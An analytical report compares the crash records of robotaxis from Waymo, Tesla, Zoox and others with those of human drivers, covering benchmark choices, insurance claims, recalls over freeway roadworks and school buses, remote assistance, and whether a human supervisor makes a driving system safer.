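In Phoenix and Los Angeles the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks are almost the same, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three and a half times as high. One reason is that Waymo weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars kept roughly to San Francisco itself. Faulty mileage data may be another reason. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal figures for San Francisco and Phoenix changed dramatically in 2024, possibly because of an error, though their conclusions held up when they tested for it.

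The choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't reverse it. If IIHS's human crash rates are used in Waymo's calculation for these four cities, and the correction for unreported crashes is restored, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 604. Waymo's 183 is then 70 percent below the expected number, instead of 82 percent. This is probably too harsh on Waymo, since it compares cars that work in the middle of San Francisco with drivers from all around the bay.

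### Insurance claims and the mix of crashes

Insurance claims are a useful check because other people file them, so the count does not depend on how a company describes its own crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that the Swiss Re study found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. The reported reductions of 88 and 92 percent imply that human drivers would have generated about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 71 to 99 percent. An earlier study over 3.8 million miles found no bodily-injury claims.

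These are liability claims, so they measure the harm a driver is to blame for more closely than crash counts do. If another car hits a Waymo from behind at a red light, the crash is counted but will not usually lead to a successful claim against Waymo. The newer cars in the study were from model years 2018 to 2021, and the study covers less than a tenth of the distance the fleet has now driven.

Jang's November 2026 study covers every operator that files federal reports. He could include them all without knowing their mileage because he asked only how the mix of crash types differs once a crash has happened. He compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles.

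Two differences appeared under every definition of a serious crash he used. Crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had a share of driverless crashes 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56. A share can fall because other kinds of crash have become more common, so these results would be weak evidence on their own. But they fit Waymo's data, in which intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes fell furthest.

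The single-vehicle result is better supported than the one for turning crashes. A language model sorted the narratives by crash type and matched the coded federal records about 74 percent of the time. For single-vehicle crashes, its mistakes made the machines look slightly worse, so correcting them would strengthen the finding. Jang could not check the sorting of turning crashes in the same way, because the federal records don't show which way the vehicles were heading. Waymo also accounts for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in his comparison, so the results represent the industry less broadly than the study's scope suggests.

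### Empty cars, slow streets and other objections

Empty cars lower the injury count, and nobody was aboard in 31 of IIHS's 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Among crashes above a set level of severity, Jang found that somebody was hurt in 44 percent of driverless crashes with people in the automated car and 14 percent of those where it was empty. The figure for all driverless crashes above that level was 28 percent, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Leaving out the empty cars narrows that gap from about 37 percentage points to 22, a reduction he estimates at 42 percent.

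That is 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash hurts someone, so it should not be subtracted from Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. As a rough adjustment, if all of Waymo's crashes had hurt people as often as the occupied ones in Jang's data, the 183 injury crashes would become about 285 and the reduction would fall to 72 percent. Airbag counts, which empty seats don't affect, give a second check. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were down 82 percent, and those that set one off in the Waymo were down 95 percent. Empty seats therefore explain a modest part of the advantage.

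The injury figures also don't account for the miles a robotaxi drives empty between fares. A private car has someone in it for every mile, but if half of a robotaxi's miles were empty, it would drive two miles for each mile it carried a passenger. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would then become 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles, which is 64 percent below the human 3.77. Half is a guess based on the share of crashed cars that were empty, because Waymo doesn't publish its miles by occupancy. Human ride-hailing drivers also travel between fares, so the adjustment would be unfair in a comparison with them.

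Waymo's record, especially its serious-injury figure, may also look better than it should because its cars use slower roads, where collisions are gentler. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human ones. Waymo replies that it compares its cars with human drivers in the same small areas, but a small area can contain both a quiet side street and a fast main road. Nobody can settle the question without human mileage by speed limit. Using easier roads would make the comparison unfair, but any benefit from driving more slowly on the same roads should count in the machine's favour, since Waymo designs its cars to keep to the limit and that is part of driving well.

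Darkness probably skews the comparison the other way. It was dark in 41 percent of Waymo's crashes and 27 percent of the human ones, which may mean the robotaxis do more of their driving at night, when human drivers crash more.

The objection holds for freeways. Waymo's comparison leaves them out, so the results give no direct evidence about who drives better at 70 mph. Yet 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas happened on interstates and freeways.

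Waymo produced much of this evidence itself, which is also a fair concern. The company answers that its methods have been peer reviewed and that anyone can download the crash lists and redo the calculations. IIHS did its own count and got similar results, but it still relied on Waymo's mileage and crash narratives. Companies do sometimes leave things out of their reports. Cruise entered a consent order with NHTSA in 2024 after failing to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to make an average injury record look like this one.

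A last objection is that robotaxis may provoke crashes that look like someone else's fault, for example by braking sharply for no good reason and being hit from behind. There is no sign so far that people hit robotaxis more often than they hit each other. Waymo's totals include every crash in which its car makes contact, regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, though with only 13 such crashes the true figure could lie anywhere between 65 percent less often and 3 percent more often.

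Jang's figures for all operators show the same pattern. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. He looked for signs of abrupt stopping and found that the automated cars were stationary in 52 percent of these crashes, compared with 65 percent for human drivers. He finds this reassuring, but a car hit while still braking hard isn't stationary, so the check can't rule out sudden braking.

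Waymo's count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, such as when a robotaxi blocks a lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it. Police data don't count such crashes against human drivers either, so the comparison is even, but neither set of figures shows how often a driver causes a crash without being in it.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026, and its driverless mileage then grew quickly. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's total in July. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that it had reached 1 million by early September. It reached 3.1 million on 18 October, about a ninetieth of Waymo's distance.

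Tesla's own safety report claims that in those 3.1 million miles its robotaxis injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives Tesla's estimates for human drivers over the same distance: 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with an airbag and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist. If those estimates are right, a fleet no better than people would have a 59 percent chance of hitting no pedestrian or cyclist, so that result is very weak evidence that the robotaxis drive better. The lack of airbag crashes is stronger evidence, because such a fleet would have less than a 2 percent chance of avoiding them all.

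Tesla reports zero injury crashes because it counts only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. This rule excludes a crash, mentioned in Tesla's report, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and somebody went to hospital. Waymo would have counted that crash. Adding it gives Tesla 1 injury crash against an estimated 9.1 for human drivers, a figure Tesla also supplied. That is still 89 percent fewer, but the plausible range is now from 39 percent to almost 100 percent fewer.

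*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla's claims, counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal files from May to September. At least six happened before the end of June, so Tesla's July claim of "zero notable incidents" depended on what it considered notable. A remote operator was driving in three of the robotaxi crashes since January, so those three are weak evidence about the software.

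This count can't fully support Motorhead's title. Twenty-four crashes in nearly 2 million miles is about 12 per million, far above the 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million for US drivers. But federal reports include many minor bumps. If only 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were worth reporting to the police, as IIHS found for the industry up to 2024, Tesla's rate would be about 2.6 per million, lower than the human rate. The share is probably higher now, because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in 2025, and at 28 percent the two rates would be about equal.

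Tesla's announcements suggest that crashes have grown more slowly than mileage, though Motorhead argues the opposite. By the end of July, the fleet had driven perhaps 450,000 miles and had nine crashes. It had 15 more over roughly the next 1.5 million miles. On those figures, crashes per mile fell by about half, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the change.

Tesla's cars also drive in easier conditions than Waymo's. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reports that they operate in six metropolitan areas, often in a small part of the city, and mostly at low speed and away from motorways. Two-thirds of the driverless miles come from Austin. Only 113,000 were in rain, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). It also reports that NHTSA is examining claims that the cars broke speed limits near schools.

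A headline crash count can easily mislead, as with the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) puts the total at eight in two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of those crashes happened while the car was operating as a driverless taxi, none at more than about 8 km/h. Both crashes that injured people happened during faster trials with a test driver aboard.

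Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can't be compared with human drivers even roughly, because it published no mileage to match its crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 10 crashes up to 2024 that a person might have reported to the police, including some with a test driver. That would be about three times the national rate for human drivers if Zoox's cars had driven 1 million miles, but less than a sixth of it if they had driven 20 million. Cruise had 41 such crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023, and it can't be judged either, for the same reason. Jang's rear-end comparison covers these smaller operators together. With the dominant company excluded, their cars still struck other vehicles from behind far less often than other drivers struck them, at a ratio of 0.14, though the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

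None of this evidence covers the Chinese operators, such as Baidu with its Apollo Go taxis. The US reporting order does not apply to their service in China, so neither IIHS nor Jang could include it. A fair test would need their crash counts and mileage, along with a comparable crash rate for human drivers in cities such as Wuhan. Waymo's results do not show how safe the Chinese fleets or Tesla's are, because the fleets run different software on different roads.

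### When a person is supervising

The mileage for driver assistance is far greater. *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) repeats Tesla's claim that its Full Self-Driving system has covered more than 16 billion kilometres and is seven times safer than a human driver. But the version customers use requires a person to watch the road and correct the system, so its crash rate measures the person and the system together.

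The rate doesn't measure how well the machine drives on its own. In a made-up example, one system makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 10,000 miles, and its drivers catch 98 percent of them. Another makes such a mistake every 100,000 miles, but its drivers have grown to trust it and catch only 80 percent. With their drivers, both systems crash once every 500,000 miles, which is better than the US average of one police-reported crash per vehicle about every 300,000 miles. Without their drivers, the first would crash about 30 times as often as people do, and the second about three times as often.

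Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and they may well use it on easier stretches and take over when the road looks difficult. If so, comparing assisted miles with all human driving makes the system look safer because its roads were easier. The mix of roads can also change from year to year. According to Motorhead, city driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of Full Self-Driving miles between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. That would raise the overall crash rate even if neither the software nor the drivers had become worse.

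For the same reason, raw totals cannot show that the technology is getting more dangerous. Motorhead counts 414 crashes on city roads in which an airbag deployed in the first nine months of 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Over a similar period, the number of subscribers rose by 67 percent to 1.74 million, according to Mundo Now's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). To work out how much of the rise in crashes reflects worse driving, we would need the mileage on those city roads and a record of who was in control when each crash began.

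Federal records rarely show who was in control at the time of a crash. The reporting order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the human may already have taken over. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in the federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. A reader who knows only that a system was engaged cannot tell whether the machine steered into danger, the driver ignored a warning, or the driver grabbed the wheel and made things worse.

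Crash records from test fleets with a safety monitor have the same ambiguity. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports that Tesla's Austin robotaxis, with monitors aboard, had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, compared with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets minor bumps against police-reported crashes and counts crashes when it should count crashed vehicles. But the monitors may have made the gap look smaller, since any crash they prevented is missing from the record. The reported severity of a crash can also change. According to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then amended it in December to an injury with hospitalisation.

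## What people still do better, and what they do worse

Waymo's cars have about four-fifths fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, yet in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks. A popular explanation for such contrasts is that people drink, speed and look at their phones, but can also cope with situations they have never seen before. Their failings are easy to document, but this ability is harder to document because nobody records the crashes that a driver's good judgement prevented.

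### How drivers fail

In 2023, 40,901 people died on American roads. According to NHTSA, 30 percent of the deaths involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 percent, 29 percent involved speeding, 8 percent involved distraction and under 2 percent involved drowsiness. Some deaths fall into more than one category, since a drunk driver may also be speeding.

The figures for distraction and drowsiness are almost certainly too low. Police have no equivalent of the blood alcohol test for tiredness, and few drivers admit they were reading a message. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated in 2024 that drowsy drivers were involved in 17.6 percent of fatal crashes between 2017 and 2021, roughly ten times the official share.

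Drivers can also stay distracted after they look back at the road. Bryan Reimer, who studies driver behaviour at MIT, told Affectiva, a company that sells driver-monitoring software, that a brief look at the road does not restore a driver's grasp of what is happening. That takes a few seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds.

A machine doesn't drink or get sleepy, and its sensors cover every direction all the time. But most people drive sober and alert on most days, and deaths are rare for the distance driven. In 2024, American traffic had 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, or one for every 83 million miles. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year would need about 6,000 years to cover that distance.

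### Where the 94 percent comes from

Supporters of automated driving often say that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey whose investigators went to crash scenes between July 2005 and December 2007. They studied 5,470 crashes serious enough for an ambulance to be called and a vehicle to be towed, and recorded a single "critical reason" for each, meaning the last failure in the chain of events before the crash.

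NHTSA's 2015 summary attributed the last failure before the crash to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the surroundings, such as ice, in another 2 percent. The rest were unknown. Of the driver failures, 41 percent were failures to notice something, 33 percent were bad decisions, such as going too fast for a bend, and 11 percent were clumsy handling. Another 7 percent were mostly cases of drivers falling asleep. The investigators did not cover crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and sleepy driving is most common, so the survey probably understates those problems.

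The summary itself warns that a critical reason is not the cause of the crash or a finding of fault. If a driver runs a stop sign hidden by a branch and crashes, the investigator may record the driver's failure to notice the sign as the critical reason, even though cutting the branch would have prevented the crash.

Even if all of those errors did cause the crashes, a machine would not prevent 94 percent of crashes, because it makes its own errors. Suppose that out of 100 crashes, it prevents nine-tenths of the 94 attributed to a driver's mistake but adds 12 that no person would have had. About 27 crashes remain (6 + 9 + 12), a reduction of about 73 percent. Other drivers' mistakes would also keep causing crashes as long as people drive most of the cars around it.

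Researchers at IIHS (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) used the same survey to estimate that a machine would avoid about a third of the crashes if its only advantages were better perception and never being incapacitated. To prevent most of the others, its designers would also have to make it put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Waymo's reduction in crashes is far larger than a third, which suggests that its designers made many of those choices, though its cars also drive on different roads from those in the survey.

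### What people do well

A driver can often tell from how someone holds their shoulders that they are about to step off the kerb. Automated driving systems make similar predictions from recordings of how people have moved. The method seems to work in ordinary encounters, since Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians are down by more than 90 percent.

Gestures are a more mixed case. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) observed pedestrians and drivers in several European cities and found that they rarely wave or signal to each other. Most of the negotiation happens through movement, such as slowing early or edging forward, which software can read and produce. Gestures matter most when they replace the normal rules, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports a November 2026 recall over how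 Waymo's cars handle intersections with manual traffic control, after a collision involving an officer who was directing traffic.

General knowledge is probably the largest human advantage. A person who has never seen wet concrete on a road still knows not to drive into it. On the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Self Driving Cars Explained*, Koopman argues that people usually handle a complete surprise correctly, while a system trained on examples may need hundreds or thousands of them. Examples of dangerous events have to come from test tracks and simulators, so somebody must first think of the event. He also points out that something rare in any given hour, such as a crash scene, is common over a year of driving.

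Koopman's main example is the Cruise robotaxi that hit a woman in San Francisco in October 2023, after another car had thrown her into its path. The software classed the impact as a side collision and moved the car, dragging her about 20 feet. Most people who had just hit someone would stop and look before moving, but some would drive away. More than 2,500 people a year die in American hit-and-run crashes.

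His argument about rare events is weaker for a large fleet than for a single car. At 13,500 miles a year, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles amount to about 20,000 years of one person's driving. An event that a person encounters once in sixty years of driving would have happened to the fleet about 330 times, which may be enough to learn from.

Drivers sometimes have to break a rule to stay safe, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. People do this without much thought, but they also break rules for worse reasons, and speeding kills people. A machine breaks a rule only if its training or its engineers allow for the exception, and it can apply that exception in the wrong place.

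### Fitts's list

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. It listed five strengths for machines: responding quickly and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. It listed six for people, all of which have a counterpart in driving.

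| People did better in 1951 | Driving software in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Lidar and radar work in complete darkness |
| Recognising patterns | Strong on common objects, less reliable on roadworks and hand signals |
| Improvising | Often stops and asks a person for advice |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Holds a detailed map of the whole city, which a new closure can make wrong |
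| Drawing general conclusions from particular cases | Learns from millions of miles, but usually needs many examples |
| Exercising judgement | Can put the wrong one of two rules first |

Fitts and his colleagues compared people with "present-day machines", so they did not claim that their list would last. In an interview shortly before 2020, Reimer said that machines are suited to black-and-white decisions, such as keeping between painted lines, and people to grey areas, such as a road with no lines. His version has dated too, because robotaxis now drive on unmarked streets every day.

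A general strength can also disappear under particular conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose work Jang discusses, matched 2,100 accidents of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 accidents of human-driven ones. The automated group was less likely to have an accident in most situations but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. That group includes cars with a human driver, so the result is weak evidence about robotaxis alone, but it gives reason to doubt that better sensors settle even the first row of the table.

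### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has filed several recalls since late 2025, and they show in unusual detail where its software does worse than a competent driver. In a recall of this kind, the company formally notifies the regulator of a safety defect, which it usually fixes by sending new software to the cars.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

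In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that entered a construction zone in May, said the car sped up even though there were signs and flashing lights ahead. A competent human driver would have passed the closed ramp and taken the next one. Someone who noticed the cones too late would at least have slowed down.

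Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved detection of roadworks, ranked them above other freeway hazards and made the car slow down when it might already be driving through them. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures.

On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the Route 101 cases involved no injuries or collisions. It then filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy.

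People drive into roadworks too, but nobody outside Waymo can say which is worse, or how much the fix helped, without knowing how often people do it and how many freeway miles Waymo's cars drove before and after the update. The machines differ in that seven of them made the same kind of mistake on one day. One person's confusion usually doesn't affect other drivers, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so many can make the same mistake. It also means a good fix reaches all of them within days.

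### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm retracts. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymos stopped correctly but then drove on too early.

The cause was a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had done no harm around school buses until a software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off to make room. A human driver would have known that a bus loading children was not about to move.

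Waymo decided on a software correction on 30 October, had it on all affected cars by 17 November, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The cars' behaviour around school buses led to 12 known citations and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). According to an NHTSA official's email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. A student was crossing the street during one of those passes.

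The update may not have worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations it knew of came after the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

Human drivers are bad at this task too. An association of state school transport officials asks bus drivers to count illegal passes on one day, and scales the result up to roughly 40 million a year nationally. Over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that is about 12.5 passes per million miles. Waymo's 19 passes in Austin would match that average if its cars had driven only 1.5 million miles there during the same months, and they may well have driven further. Neither count catches every pass, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the cars were much worse than people.

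NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus picking up children in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth human driver passed while it waited for an answer. The assistant wrongly replied "No", so the Waymo drove on. The car behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus illegally to six.

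The recalls suggest that the cars now have more difficulty with judgement, the last item on Fitts's list of human strengths, than with seeing. In the school-bus cases the cars had recognised that they should stop, and in some of the freeway cases the software gave priority to the wrong hazard. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane it could not cross and slow down without stopping.

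### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. Most people know this or work it out by watching other drivers, although a busy crossing still becomes slow and tense.

Waymo's cars were programmed to follow the rule too. The company said a few days later that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But its engineers had also set them to request confirmation from a remote assistant in some cases, a precaution from the early days of the service. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed. Cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff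 had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. It gives no source for either number, and its version of the January school-bus case contradicts the NTSB's.

A simplified example shows how a precaution that works on an ordinary day can fail in a power cut. Suppose 50 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 100 a minute. If 800 cars each drive for four minutes before a signal prompts a request for help, they initially send 200 requests a minute. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped, waiting for answers. The other 400 then send 100 requests a minute, which the assistants can just handle, and each stopped car waits four minutes for its answer.

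Stopping when in doubt usually makes a crash less harmful or leaves someone else at fault. Jang found that in crashes between vehicles crossing paths at a junction, the driverless car was already stationary in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human drivers in the same position. But a stopped car can also block a fire engine or, when hundreds stop at once, a whole district.

Waymo responded by telling its cars when an area has lost power, so that they cross dark signals with fewer requests for confirmation. The California DMV also announced tighter rules in April, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's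 *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### Remote assistance

Waymo's remote assistants see what the car's cameras show, answer queries from its software and can suggest a path, for example round a blocked lane. Waymo says that they do not steer or brake and that the car may reject their advice. But in the January case in Austin, a car that had already stopped for a bus accepted an assistant's wrong advice about it, which shows that assistants can still decide what a car does next without controlling it directly.

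Companies publish little about how often cars ask for help. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, after *The New York Times* reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. If all the cars were out and every assistant was always helping one car, people would be helping for about 2.3 percent of the fleet's driving time. The true share is probably much lower, since Waymo needs spare assistants for busy periods.

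The claim that a Waymo drives itself is accurate for steering, braking and avoiding collisions, which leave no time to consult a person. It is less accurate for choosing a manoeuvre in an unusual scene, where the car can request human help. These requests come when human general knowledge is most useful, so the help could matter a good deal to the result even though it is used only a small share of the time.

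Waymo's crash record reflects the combined performance of its software and the staff who assist when a car needs help. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis can rely on that combined record, because it would get both the software and the staff. Someone thinking of buying a driverless car should ask who will provide that help.

### Models that reason about unusual scenes

Since 2024 several developers have tried to give cars some of the general knowledge that people use. They start with a vision-language model, a system trained on huge numbers of images and texts, which include burning cars and flooded roads in some form. They then train the model to drive by teaching it to describe what matters in a scene, decide what to do and produce a path for the car.

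NVIDIA's driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short chain of causes and effects before it plans, such as slowing down because cones are closing the lane ahead. On difficult cases, its planning was up to 12 percent more accurate than that of a similar model that produced only a path. This is evidence that the reasoning helps, but it doesn't show how far either model is from a good human driver.

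A dataset that Waymo's researchers released in 2025 allows a closer comparison with people. It contains 4,021 recordings of scenes that each make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving. A model proposes a path for the next few seconds and gets a score out of 10 for how well that path agrees with ones that human experts rated. *Poutine* (Rowe and colleagues, 2025), a fairly small vision-language model, scored 8.12 on one part of the data, almost as high as the path the expert driver actually took. It won that year's competition with 7.99 on a separate test.

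The gap has nearly closed by that measure, but the measure is narrow. The model is given a recording and outputs one path, and nothing in the scene reacts to it. These tests therefore don't cover how a car would recover after going the wrong way round a cone.

Waymo announced in December 2025 that its own system pairs a fast component for immediate reactions with a slower vision-language model for rare scenes. The first Phoenix cars drove into roadworks four months later. Waymo did not state in its recall filing whether those cars were using the slower model, so the failures don't prove that the approach is wrong. The school-bus defect is still a warning, because the software reached the wrong answer by making one inference too many. A longer chain of reasoning can help a car understand a strange scene, but each added step could also lead it to wrongly decide not to stop.

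## Whether a human and a machine together drive better than either alone

If people fail mostly through inattention and machines mostly through poor judgement, a car that uses both should crash less than a car that uses only one. Suppose a driver overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the machine also overlooks one in 1,000, and either can prevent the crash alone. If their lapses are unrelated, they will both miss only one hazard in a million. The numbers are invented, but this reasoning is why many engineers want to keep a person in the car even as the software improves.

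### The case for partnership

Bryan Reimer, who would give machines the clear-cut decisions and people the grey areas, told Affectiva that future cars would either be robots with no driver on board or combine the driver's abilities with the software's. He said the combination would be safer than a driver or software alone in less predictable situations. Felts reports in *Bryan Reimer Argues Against "Level 3" Autonomous Vehicles* that he thinks cars that hand control back to a person will confuse people, and that he would go straight from Level 2 to Level 4.

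In 2017, as head of the Toyota Research Institute, Gill Pratt told Ackerman in *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy* that machines are very good at staying vigilant, while people are very good at handling difficult traffic because they can imagine what other drivers will do. He also rejected the idea that saving lives requires driverless cars, calling it "backwards thinking" in IEEE Spectrum's *Gill Pratt of Toyota*. Even if a driverless car turned out to be ten times safer, he argued, the same sensors and software could protect someone who is still driving.

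Lex Fridman, then at MIT, made the most detailed case for a human and a machine driving together. In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2018) argued that driving is very difficult, that people are "in fact great drivers", and that they can learn to work well with software. A driverless car needs exceptional sensors, maps and planning because it has to cope with the rarest 1 percent of situations by itself. With a driver aboard, those parts only have to be good, but the car must be exceptional at sensing what the driver is doing and communicating with them. His prototype estimated the driver's gaze, mental load and activity 30 times a second, and displayed how uncertain the software was about the scene ahead.

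Fridman thought the choice depended on whether it is easier to solve driving perfectly or to manage a person's trust and attention perfectly. He didn't think the answer was close, and he built his prototype on the belief that managing people is easier. Waymo's record weakens this framing, because its cars don't drive perfectly but still have far fewer injury crashes than people do on city streets. On roads where no driverless car has such a record, it is still an open question whether anyone can manage a driver's attention well enough.

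### When a supervisor makes the car safer

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the driver watches as closely as someone who is steering and never makes things worse. A simple formula shows what happens when those assumptions fail:

crashes per mile = *e* × (1 − *c*) + *h*

Here *e* is the number of dangerous errors the machine makes per mile, and *c* is the share of them that the supervisor catches. The last term, *h*, is the number of harmful interventions per mile, such as swerving away from a shadow when the car was driving safely. For simplicity, every uncaught error and every harmful intervention counts as a crash. Without a supervisor the crash rate would be *e*, so the supervisor helps only if:

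*e* × *c* > *h*

Three invented cases, with all figures per million miles, show how the balance shifts as the machine improves:

| Machine's dangerous errors | Share the supervisor catches | Errors left | Harmful interventions | Crashes with the supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The first two cars crash equally often, although the second has a machine ten times better. The better machine makes supervising duller, so its supervisor catches only half the errors. In the bottom row, the supervisor makes crashes more frequent. The machine alone would crash once every million miles, but with a supervisor who wrongly steps in once every 500,000 miles, it crashes once every 400,000.

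The same clumsy supervisor would still make the worst car safer. Adding two harmful interventions to the top row gives 7 crashes per million miles, compared with 100 without a supervisor. So whether supervision helps depends on how good the machine is.

Human interventions sometimes do harm. In Austin, a Waymo drove past the school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The assistant was answering a question while the car stood still, which is much easier than grabbing the wheel at 70 mph.

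A pair also has to beat the person driving alone, and it can fail to do so even when the supervisor greatly improves on the machine. In the top row, the supervisor prevents 95 percent of the machine's errors, yet the car still crashes once every 200,000 miles, more often than the average American driver, who has one police-reported crash per 300,000. The comparison with the unaided driver matters most for driver assistance, since nobody proposes to let those systems drive unsupervised. It is more useful to compare a supervised robotaxi with the machine alone.

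### Boredom and lost practice

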